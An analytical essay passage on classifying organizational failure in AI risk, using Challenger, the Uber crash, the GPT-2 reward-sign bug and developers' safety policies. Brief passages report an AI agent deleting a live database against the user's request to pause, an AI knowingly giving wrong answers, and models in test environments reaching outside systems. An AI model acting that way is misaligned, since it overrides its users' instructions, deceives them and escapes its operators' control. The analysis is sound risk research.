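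A paper from September 2026 gives a more systematic account. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four mechanisms behind the habit in its title, which Vaughan described at NASA:

| Mechanism | How it works | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is unsafe | NASA's schedule had already slipped several times before Challenger |
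| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Each shuttle flight that survived O-ring erosion made the next approval easier |
| Structural secrecy | Divided work and reporting lines keep information from those who could act on it | Operators at Three Mile Island handled anomalies informally, without systematic reports |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to trust the companies they regulate | Boeing employees did much of the certification work that US regulators nominally oversaw |

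An organization can complete every required safety procedure while still having production pressure, weak oversight, false assurance and structural secrecy. Neither a component fault nor misuse explains this. But the first two factors overlap with structural risk, because production pressure often comes from customers or rivals and weak oversight involves a regulator. Only false assurance and structural secrecy are entirely internal to the organization.

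Some evidence suggests that these mechanisms are widespread. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found them in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But those studies had applied the idea of normalized deviance, which probably made them more likely to find it. The paper's own three cases were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended badly. The paper acknowledges that they show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they lead to disaster.

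The paper concedes that it has no conclusive evidence that deviance is becoming normal at AI developers. A developer that keeps revising its safety policy may be lowering its standards, or it may be learning. The paper proposes checking what prompts the revisions, which should be new information about safety if the developer is learning and competitors' moves if deviance is becoming normal. The published policies would allow such a study, but the paper leaves it to future work.

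Even for Challenger, investigators disagreed about which mechanism mattered most. The Rogers Commission found that those who decided to launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the continuing opposition of the contractor's engineers, and that they would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known everything. The House Committee on Science and Technology replied that information about the faulty joints had reached every level of shuttle management. It blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people, who kept the shuttle flying while they pursued a 27-month repair program. It also thought NASA's internal communications carried too much information and did too little to sort out what was important. The two accounts call for different remedies, since better reporting would do little for managers who already had the facts and failed to grasp them. But both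 place the failure inside the organization, so both support the second premise.

### Whether organizational remedies work

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI developers appoint a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for assessing and reducing risk. An internal audit team would check how well the company manages risk and report directly to the board. The company would also write response plans that set out who does what if a model misbehaves or someone breaks into its systems. They also recommend hiring outside teams to attack models and releasing products in stages, but these measures are weaker evidence for a separate category because they also work against software faults and misuse.

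The paper supports its proposals partly by noting that they are common in finance and medicine, but that doesn't show they work. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk department and still collapsed. There is also little experience with these practices in AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that audits of system and organizational safety are not common in the field.

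Research on high-reliability organizations offers better evidence. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts how a Berkeley group led by Todd LaPorte noticed in the 1980s that some hazardous organizations had a much better record than expected. The group studied the US air traffic control system, the power operations of a Californian utility and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They interviewed staff alone and in groups and watched them work.

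Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, lists five habits in which later work summarized the findings:

- Staff study every known failure and near miss, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.
- The organization distrusts simple explanations, so it recruits people with varied backgrounds and holds frequent adversarial reviews.
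- A small group always has a detailed picture of what the system is doing.
- Teams rehearse surprises and practice improvising.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of anomalies circulate widely instead of following a fixed path.

The last habit partly answers Perrow's worry that no organization can combine central control with local discretion. Staff in these organizations make decisions within their expertise, while managers are always available.

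The Berkeley group's choice of cases limits what its findings can prove. It picked organizations that it already considered highly reliable and never set out to test a large sample. The work therefore cannot show whether organizations that suffered disasters had the same habits. Perrow had the reverse complaint, that some plants had the conditions blamed for accidents but had no accident. According to Bourrier, the researchers did not intend to give recommendations either. They reserved the label for organizations that society does not allow to fail, and they never applied it to NASA. Most AI developers would not qualify, since they routinely release products with known flaws and improve them later.

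Bourrier's own fieldwork at four nuclear plants comes closer to a comparison. Staff often adjusted the rules informally at some plants and rarely did at others, and she attributes the difference to how the plants were organized. This is reasonable evidence that organizational design changes behavior, but it does not show that the plants with fewer adjustments were safer. She stresses that some adjustments are good for safety.

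### Sagan's objections and the replies

Scott Sagan, whose doubts about backup systems Perrow cites, challenged the optimistic reading of this research in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), that the researchers' theory does not assume perfectly rational people. But he found accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system despite its excellent public record, and many of them could have become catastrophes with slightly worse luck.

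Sagan gave several reasons to doubt that good management could be relied on. Leaders have other goals besides safety. People who fear blame conceal or soften their reports, so the organization learns less than it should. Strict discipline can lead to loyalty and secrecy. A clean record is also hard to interpret when disasters are rare. An organization with a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of going 30 years without one, so such a record is weak evidence that the annual risk is below 1%.

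LaPorte replied that his group's work followed on from Perrow's and did not compete with it. Perrow disagreed, and suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied. A more useful reply comes from LaPorte's colleague Gene Rochlin, who regretted the name "high reliability" because it suggested an absolute standard. Bourrier explains that the group was interested in organizations that had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicted. Such organizations may still have plenty of near misses. This answers the charge of complacency but doesn't solve the problem of measurement, because a low accident count could still reflect luck.

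Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that the two camps misunderstood each other because neither had defined its terms carefully, and in particular had not distinguished reliability from safety. Uber's built-in pause before hard braking, for example, worked reliably but made the car more dangerous. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) consider the findings on high-reliability organizations to be of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, which would probably include advanced AI.

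Dietterich, a computer scientist, is more hopeful. He argues that people and AI systems in high-risk settings should together form a high-reliability organization. Engineers could build AI systems that watch for anomalies and near misses and pass each problem to the person best able to handle it. He also suggests that AI could monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence and stop operations when it finds them. He makes these proposals in a short note and reports no tests of them. By Perrow's reasoning, such a monitor would also add complexity.

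Dietterich also proposes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. This proposal is the most relevant to classification. In 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of alerts were false. Dietterich thinks a police force could still use the technology safely at such events if staff checked every alert. He contrasts this with its use in body cameras worn by US police, where an officer confronting someone believed to be armed would have no time to check. The software could be identical in both settings, but whether its use is acceptable depends on the organization, so a remedy limited to the model would not address the difference.

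Good habits do not transfer easily to a new organization. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. A safety culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, for example, but the decision will stand only if the organization has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. The evidence for the third premise is moderate. Organizations running similar technology differ in ways that plausibly affect safety, but little evidence shows that a particular remedy, such as a chief risk officer, would make an AI developer safer.

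### Neglect

The premise that organizational failure is neglected has the least support. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* reports that organizations have attracted far less attention than the capabilities of AI systems, but it does not count papers, researchers or funding. Hendrycks and colleagues give a ratio of one paper on AI safety to every fifty on general capabilities, but this covers all safety research. The Singapore Consensus reports that audits are scarce, which is some evidence that organizations get too little scrutiny in practice.

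None of this shows that the lack of a category causes the neglect. To test that, researchers could compare the attention organizations received before and after a widely used taxonomy gave them a category. The limited evidence available points mildly the other way. Hendrycks and colleagues created their category in 2023, and three years later others were still complaining of neglect. Google DeepMind recognizes structural risks as a category in its approach to safety but sets them aside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers organizations under the assessment of whole systems, without giving them their own category. A separate category may well help, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient for organizations to get attention.

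### Accidents by another name

Hendrycks and colleagues make their own case harder by describing the causes of organizational risks as "accidental". They assign each category a kind of cause, and three of the four line up closely with the usual division into misuse, accident and structural risk:

| Category in the scheme | Kind of cause | Nearest usual category |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Misuse |
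| AI race | Environmental or structural | Structural risk |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Accident |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Accident |

Read this way, the scheme keeps the usual three categories and only divides accidents into those that arise from an organization and those that arise from a system's own goals. That division could still be useful, because a company would respond to the two kinds differently. But "accidental" is a poor word for many organizational failures, because they result partly from deliberate decisions. Uber, for example, decided to remove the second operator, though nobody there wanted to hurt a pedestrian.

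The paper's story about a weak safety culture raises a different difficulty. An AI company has hired a chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the next model could help people hack critical systems. The other executives are unconcerned, and one remarks that competitors have done much less. The officer reluctantly approves the plan. After release, police arrest an inexperienced hacker who used the model to get unusually far into a bank's network. The company fixes that specific problem and prepares a larger model. The officer objects again, fails to win a delay, and resigns, bound by an agreement not to criticize the company. A more agreeable successor approves the model. Terrorists then use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets from governments.

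Someone who classifies risks by the final act would call this story misuse, and the remark about competitors makes it partly an example of the AI race as well. The story also poses a problem for the proposed remedies, since the company had a chief risk officer throughout. The officer had good judgment but no power to delay a release, so the story supports giving such a person authority more than it supports creating the post.

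The counterfactual test gives some reason to call the failure organizational. If these terrorists had been caught early, another group could still have exploited the same model, but neither group could have used it this way if the company had acted on the warnings. Changing the company's behavior therefore removes more of the danger than removing one set of attackers, even though the attackers did the harm.

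### Does organizational failure only let other dangers through?

A critic could conclude from the story that organizational failure never causes harm directly and only lets other dangers through, much as a broken lock lets in a burglar but is not itself a crime. On this view, AI risks come from malicious people and faulty systems, and a weak organization should be listed among the reasons safeguards fail, rather than among the risks.

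One reply is that organizations sometimes cause harm on their own. In their October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that choices which each look reasonable locally can combine to produce a dangerous outcome, with no malicious individual and no misaligned AI. Dietterich's example of body cameras shows how this might happen. If a police force gave its officers face recognition with a known rate of false alarms and no time to check them, the software would be performing as expected, and the mistake would be the decision to deploy it. But this only partly answers the objection, because the harm would still depend on a false alarm from the software, and any "AI risk" must involve an AI system somewhere.

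A better reply is that anyone who excludes organizations because they merely enable other dangers should also exclude competition. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that competitive pressure also tends to work through other mechanisms "rather than as a separate initiating event". A race between companies does harm indirectly, by leading them to test less, release earlier or grant a system more access. Yet most lists of AI risk include competition in some form, whether as a race or as part of structural risk.

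The critic could accept this and remove both competition and organizational weakness from the list, treating them as conditions that make harmful events more likely or more damaging. The list would then contain only the events that start the harm. That would be consistent, and it would suit a database that must count each incident once. But it would also return attention to the last step in the causal chain, the focus Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to.

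Sienicki and Sienicki keep organizational failure on their list and accept that the pathways overlap. They ask analysts to trace the connections, such as weak permissions giving a system more access than it needs, or poor evaluation missing dangerous behavior. They add that shared responsibility can support effective checks if everyone's role and power to intervene are clear, but becomes a weakness when there are gaps between roles. A planner can act on that advice without deciding whether the eventual harm would count as misuse or an accident. The objection therefore succeeds against using organizational failure as an exclusive category for counting incidents, but is much weaker against giving it a separate place in a plan for preventing them.

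## The case for counting it as an accident

Treating organizational failure as a kind of accident would be the simplest way to avoid counting an incident twice. Such failures are also rarely malicious, but counting them as accidents for that reason requires a broader definition than the usual one. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software held back the car's brakes exactly as designed, so the crash fits fully only if an accident is any harm that nobody intended. Whether the word "accident" excuses anyone too easily is a separate question about responsibility.

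Safety engineers have long studied management as well as machines. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines safety engineering as an interdisciplinary field that aims to reduce harm from developing and deploying engineered systems. It discusses a proposal by Weidinger and colleagues to treat AI safety and AI ethics as parts of a version of this field that covers both social and technical causes. The six organizational lessons in *Unsafe at any AUC* come from the same tradition. On this view, AI researchers could learn what they need about organizations from the existing literature on accidents, although *Unsafe at any AUC* reports that they pay too little attention to it.

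The remaining argument is that adding a category would mean counting some incidents twice. The Kenwood alarm, for example, involved both a detector error and a communication failure. Avoiding double counting is a good reason to give each incident a single entry, but that entry can list several causes.

### Between good faith and indifference

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, already do roughly what these arguments recommend. They sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, then add "risk amplifiers" that make all three more likely or more severe. Accidents are one amplifier, alongside competitive races, corporate indifference, failures to cooperate and the unpredictability of AI progress. Someone counting incidents could avoid double counting by sorting them into the three main categories and noting any amplifiers separately.

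Grey and Segerie define accidents narrowly, however, as unintentional failures that happen although developers have good intentions and follow "reasonable safety practices". Indifference means that a company knows its product is dangerous and sells it anyway, as Ford did with the Pinto. Many organizational failures fall between the two. Uber's test group had no formal safety plan, which is hardly reasonable practice, but nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that it knowingly traded lives for profit. Grey and Segerie's own list of accident causes includes inadequate testing, which is also hard to reconcile with reasonable practice.

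Calling a disaster an accident can hide the decisions that led to it. Grey and Segerie, for example, classify the Challenger disaster as an accident and attribute it to a missing O-ring. The O-ring was in place, but it failed in cold weather after engineers had warned that it might. Someone who thought the part was simply missing would check the parts more carefully next time, but would have no reason to ask who could have stopped the launch.

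### Google DeepMind's four areas

In April 2025, Google DeepMind described four areas of risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*:

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
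| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | An AI running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it | "Incentives, culture, etc." | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

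Each area groups risks that call for similar remedies, and the areas differ mainly in who, if anyone, has bad intent. The paper states that this is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. It is therefore fairer to judge the scheme by whether it would lead someone to the right remedies for an organizational failure than by whether it covers everything.

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the AI knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses "know" broadly, to cover anything present in the system itself or in its training. Rejecting loan applicants because of a learned bias against a minority is therefore misalignment, while telling a joke about death to someone at a funeral is a mistake if nobody had told the model about the funeral. A mistake must also happen within a short sequence of outputs, so that the surroundings stay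 roughly the same.

Suppose a tester at an AI company reports that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a drug. A manager doesn't read the report, the company releases the chatbot, and patients get hurt. This isn't misuse, because the patients meant no harm. If faulty training data caused the bad advice, the harm counts as misalignment, and if the chatbot lacked some fact about the patient, it counts as a mistake. The unread report doesn't affect the classification, although reading it could have prevented the harm in either case.

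Structural risk does not quite fit, though it looks more promising because its drivers include culture and its definition mentions interactions among multiple people. The definition excludes harm that a change in one person's behavior would have prevented, and here the manager could have prevented the harm by reading the report. Google DeepMind also expects structural causes to unfold slowly enough to leave plenty of time to counteract them. Its examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships and misinformation that strains democracies, but no breakdowns inside an AI developer.

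The remedies for structural risk also fit organizational failure poorly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets structural risks aside partly because they are hard for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions. That may be true of a race between companies, but a developer is better placed than anyone else to change its own reporting lines. If it classifies its weak safety culture as a structural risk, it may wrongly conclude that society must solve the problem.

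Some of the paper's examples of mistakes could easily have organizational causes. In one, the AI in charge of the power grid does not know about maintenance. Perhaps a sensor had failed, or a repair crew had told a supervisor who never updated the records. Both count as something the AI did not know, but a better sensor would help only in the first case. The paper even mentions Challenger, though only as an analogy. An AI that splits a task into many parts may lose sight of problems in one of them, much as NASA's upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough.

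### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also leaves mistakes out of scope, because it expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. It argues that these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. It says the danger is greater in military uses and in research that produces a harmful technology before anyone understands the risk. It recommends making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying it in stages and using "shields", which check that an action is safe before the AI carries it out.

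The claim is more modest than it sounds, because "severe" here means bad enough to significantly harm humanity. By that standard, the Tempe crash is no counterexample, and even the thousands of deaths at Bhopal might not be one. The paper acknowledges that this high bar partly explains the good record. The bar also makes the record weak evidence, because few technologies have been powerful enough to do that much damage through a mistake.

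More seriously, the claim holds only "as long as we continue to apply" safety engineering to AI, and organizational failures often consist of not applying it. Volvo's automatic braking was in effect a shield, and Uber switched it off. The paper gives self-driving cars as an example of careful deployment in stages, but Elaine Herzberg died during Uber's road testing, soon after the company had halved the number of operators in each car.

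Grey and Segerie draw on the same paper and recommend similar practices, but specify that these reduce accidents "when properly implemented", which they say requires enforcement through industry standards and regulation. In their view, AI developers often follow the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software, while aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power became safe partly through liability rules and regulators that AI largely lacked in 2025. If so, "continue" is the wrong word for many developers, because they have not yet adopted these practices.

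The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, gives a small example in its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In July 2025, an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform then hurriedly added safeguards, including a separation between live databases and those used for development. Many software teams routinely keep the two apart, so the platform was at fault for not doing so, though the AI may also have made a mistake in deleting the database.

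Google DeepMind accepts a version of this point for military AI, warning that competitive pressure could lead people to deploy systems despite the risks. Commercial developers face such pressure too, usually with less at stake. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that even full compliance doesn't guarantee safety. At most, the claim supports the conclusion that severe mistakes are unlikely where organizations apply safety engineering well. Someone still has to find out which organizations do, and a plan that sets mistakes aside doesn't assign that work to anyone.

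### Organizations as managers of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats organizational failure mainly as a problem of risk management. Of its three categories of risk, malfunctions come closest to accidents. They include unreliable output, such as fabricated information or flawed code, and the loss of human control over AI. Organizational culture, leadership and incentives appear in a later chapter, under "risk governance". That chapter describes practices such as deciding who is responsible for each risk, recording incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It also notes that no established mechanism exists to check, before a release, whether a developer was right to accept the remaining risk.

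This arrangement suits a report about risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, since companies were ignoring warnings long before AI existed. Its drawback is that when a company appears only as the manager of safeguards, readers can easily overlook it as a reason for several of them to fail together. Bengio and colleagues recognize that organizations that deploy AI may face pressure to cut costly safeguards, such as limits on what a system has permission to do. But they use slices of Swiss cheese to illustrate the value of combining independent safeguards, with one slice covering the holes in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* criticizes the older Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, when they depend on how the system is structured. One company may also control all the safeguards, as Uber did.

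The World Internet Conference comes closer to treating organizations as a source of risk. Its report describes how risks can arise and build up through permissions, the setup of workflows and organizational review, and then spread through processes such as approvals and customer service. But it sorts risks by their impact, into five areas:

- misuse and crime
- the integrity of information
- critical systems
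- social cognition and structure
- catastrophic and existential risks

None of these categories is about organizations, so similar lapses are placed in different ones. Misconfigured permissions appear under critical systems because they can disrupt public services. Misconfigured test environments, which allowed models from the AI company Anthropic to reach and affect outside systems, appear under catastrophic and existential risks. This placement is consistent, since the possible consequences differ, but someone trying to prevent misconfiguration would have to look in both categories.

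The World Internet Conference assesses governance by country rather than by company. Of the 24 countries it examined, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Such arrangements would help expose organizational weaknesses before they cause an accident. But a country can have a good reporting system while its companies know little about what is going wrong inside them.

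### The flipped reward sign

A programming error at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes it possible to compare these classifications on a single event. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. Labelers from a contractor, Scale AI, read four possible continuations at a time and chose the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, which predicted how much people would like a given text, and then trained GPT-2 to maximize this reward:

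R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation, r is the predicted score, and π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the new and original versions of GPT-2 would write that continuation. The last term is a penalty of strength β that keeps the new version close to ordinary language. In a related experiment without the penalty, the model produced gibberish that repeated "easily" over and over.

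While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have led to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. In effect, the model was maximizing −r(x, y) with the usual penalty, and training favored fluent text that the labelers would hate. The labelers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

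Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labelers a version of the "Andon cord", which workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull to stop the line when they see a defect. Any labeler could then have stopped the training. The suggestion implies that labelers could see the output while the researchers slept. But in the setup the paper describes, Scale's software sent back only the number of the chosen continuation, so a labeler faced with four obscene passages could pick the least bad one but could not report through that channel that something had gone wrong.

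Grey and Segerie classify the event as an accident and blame a single misplaced character, while Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under organizational risks. By the definitions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, it would probably be misalignment, because a wrong reward function is a faulty input to training. Google DeepMind's strategy against misalignment begins with better oversight, meaning more accurate judgments of an AI's output. Here the labelers could presumably recognize obscene text, but the code reversed their judgments and they had no power to intervene.

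If OpenAI had recorded the event only as a bug, its engineers would have corrected the sign and perhaps added an automatic test for it. Both steps are worthwhile, but neither would help with a different error that began overnight. According to the same paper, the quality of the labels sometimes dropped, and the researchers often didn't notice until a training run was over, or well after. The two faults are unrelated, so a list of bugs would not connect them, but a record of how long each went unnoticed would show that the team had a recurring weakness in monitoring its training runs.

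Such a record would also show more clearly how another planned change would help. When the team collected labels during training, its system interleaved gathering them with training the reward model and GPT-2, so a bug in any one task could break everything. In Perrow's terms, the system was tightly coupled. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to AI must identify the interactions involved. One is easy to identify here, because the reversed reward was so damaging only in combination with the reversed penalty. The researchers planned to work in batches in future, finishing each step before starting the next. They wanted simpler software and easier quality control, but the pauses would also give people time to look at the output.

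Supporters of the accident category could reply that a competent safety engineer would investigate all of this anyway, and might install an automatic check that stops training when the output turns obscene. That is true of a full investigation, but whoever files the incident may record only the most immediate cause, as Jiao and colleagues did with the Kenwood alarm. An accident category would need a separate field for organizational causes to preserve what an investigator learns.

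The example is mild. Ziegler and colleagues report no harm outside the project, and nobody could reasonably expect a small research team to stay awake for every experiment. The lack of a way to stop the run was therefore closer to a latent condition than a full organizational failure, though it would be much more serious in a system the public was already using.

An Andon cord would also depend on working conditions, because labelers would probably pull it only if they were confident that they wouldn't lose their jobs for doing so. Scale mixed questions with known answers into the work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them, so labelers may have had good reason to keep answering instead of raising problems.

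## The case for counting it as structural risk

Customers, investors and ambitious managers often reward speed, so a company may have good reasons to skip a check even when something looks wrong. If it became more careful, a less careful rival might take its customers and cause the same harm. People who count organizational failure as structural risk conclude that reforming one company changes little, and that governments should make skipping checks less rewarding for every company.

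This argument rests on two claims, that outside pressure makes companies fail and that reforming a single company achieves little. The first can be true even when the second is false. For example, if one company gives in to pressure that its rivals resist, reforming that company would prevent the harm.

### Career and market pressure at Uber

The main illustration is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's reading of the Tempe crash. In their account, Uber's engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. More or more capable engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that reducing the risk also required changing these pressures.

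They wrote in February 2019, before the NTSB's final report cited more technical reasons: false alarms and radar interference. The explanations are compatible, since a car that brakes hard for no reason is both dangerous and embarrassing. But the engineers' reasons for these decisions are less well established than the decisions themselves.

The pressures also came from different sources. Uber had little control over the market for self-driving cars, but its chief executive could have changed the engineers' incentives by judging the unit on its safety record as well as its progress.

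### A perspective or a category

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, define structural causes as incentives that make people more likely to do something harmful, even if they are competent and well-intentioned. They describe structure primarily as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. They list the Uber crash as a risk with structural causes and add that it could also count as an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence. Other risks need no incompetence or malice. For instance, capable, well-meaning companies might gradually hand control to AI systems because they could not otherwise stay competitive.

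If structure is a perspective, then counting organizational failure as structural risk means examining the conditions that led to it, and doesn't require moving it to a different category. Someone investigating an unread safety report would still ask who should have read it, but would also ask what that person's bonus depended on, why the team was short of staff, and whether teams at rival companies were equally short.

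The definition does not specify where incentives come from, so both a bonus scheme and a competitor count as structural. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes structural risks more narrowly, as harms for which "no single agent is at fault", which would exclude harms from a reckless bonus scheme that a company designed. The broader definition covers most organizational failures, but it groups incentives that a chief executive could change within a week with incentives that only a new law could change.

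Clarke and Whittlestone also argue that it makes no sense, on their reading, to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. As a made-up example, suppose a developer has a 4% chance of a serious accident each year when it faces strong competition and has weak internal checks, and a 1% chance if either condition goes away. Easing the competition would remove three quarters of the risk, and so would fixing the checks, so someone could truthfully attribute 75% of the risk to structure and 75% to the organization. The figures add up to more than 100% because the two remedies would remove much of the same risk.

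Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. They accept that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warn that its boundaries would be vague. A reader commented on the post that "accident" was too kind a word, because the Uber engineers had knowingly put looking good ahead of safety. Clarke replied that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a complicated mixture of them. He had come to think that sorting cases by which of these "mostly" caused them was unclear and probably unnecessary.

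### Replacing the firm

Choosing a remedy still requires knowing how much a company's surroundings contributed to its failure. One way to estimate this is to ask whether other companies from the same market would have failed in its place, facing the same customers, investors and laws. If nearly all of them would have, changing the incentives is the more promising remedy, but if few would have, the main problem is inside the company.

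The test has some weaknesses. Companies can all fail in the same way without outside pressure, perhaps because they share a mistaken belief about the technology. A company that does better may simply have more money, so its success does not prove that a poorer rival could have matched it. And if a careful company refuses to release a dangerous product, a careless one may release something similar a few months later, so the harm might still happen.

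The evidence on the Tempe crash includes only one company for comparison, Cruise, which kept its second operators. Far more information is available about the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

### Differences between AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, safety tests and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. There were six domains, with 37 indicators between them, and each expert decided how much weight an indicator deserved. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. These are the overall scores and the grades in three of the domains:

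| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

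Anthropic and xAI are both American companies competing to build leading models, yet their scores are far apart. Within about half a year, Meta also rose from sixth to fourth in the rankings while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Market conditions that both companies shared do not easily explain these changes.

Some of the differences concern who can stop a release. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI had not defined who makes deployment decisions, while Anthropic has a named officer who must approve them. Since these companies operate in much the same market, the differences suggest that each had some choice about how to organize itself.

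However, the scores partly measure openness. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores, and answering it was one of the indicators. xAI fell in the rankings the first time it did not respond. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. Only one of the six domains focuses on outcomes, so the index is weak evidence that companies with lower scores cause more harm.

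The same index also contains evidence that the companies are converging. No company scored above a C+ overall. None had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous.

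Companies seem to differ most on measures that probably require little sacrifice, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, and to behave more alike on measures that could make them fall behind competitors, such as delaying a model. If so, whether another company would have avoided a failure depends on the kind of failure. Another company might well have protected an employee who raised a concern, but it might not have held back a profitable model because of what the employee reported.

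### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-documented retreat is Anthropic's. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the framework specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

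Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Much of the protection it thinks more powerful models will need appears only in the recommendations. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

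Its main reason closely matches the structural argument. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for collective action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that some planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND, for example, judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic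 and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes that declaring a model to have crossed one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but his account shows how competition can lead to organizational failure when the people who assess a risk know which conclusion would harm their employer.

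These explanations need some caution, because a company that weakens a promise has an interest in blaming its competitors. According to the policy, the situation it describes, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones take the lead, "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was responding to pressure it expected. Karnofsky also presents the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws, and writes that he has been pushing for it for about a year. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* proposed judging such revisions by what prompts them, but that test does not settle the matter, because Anthropic cited both lessons from experience and its competitors.

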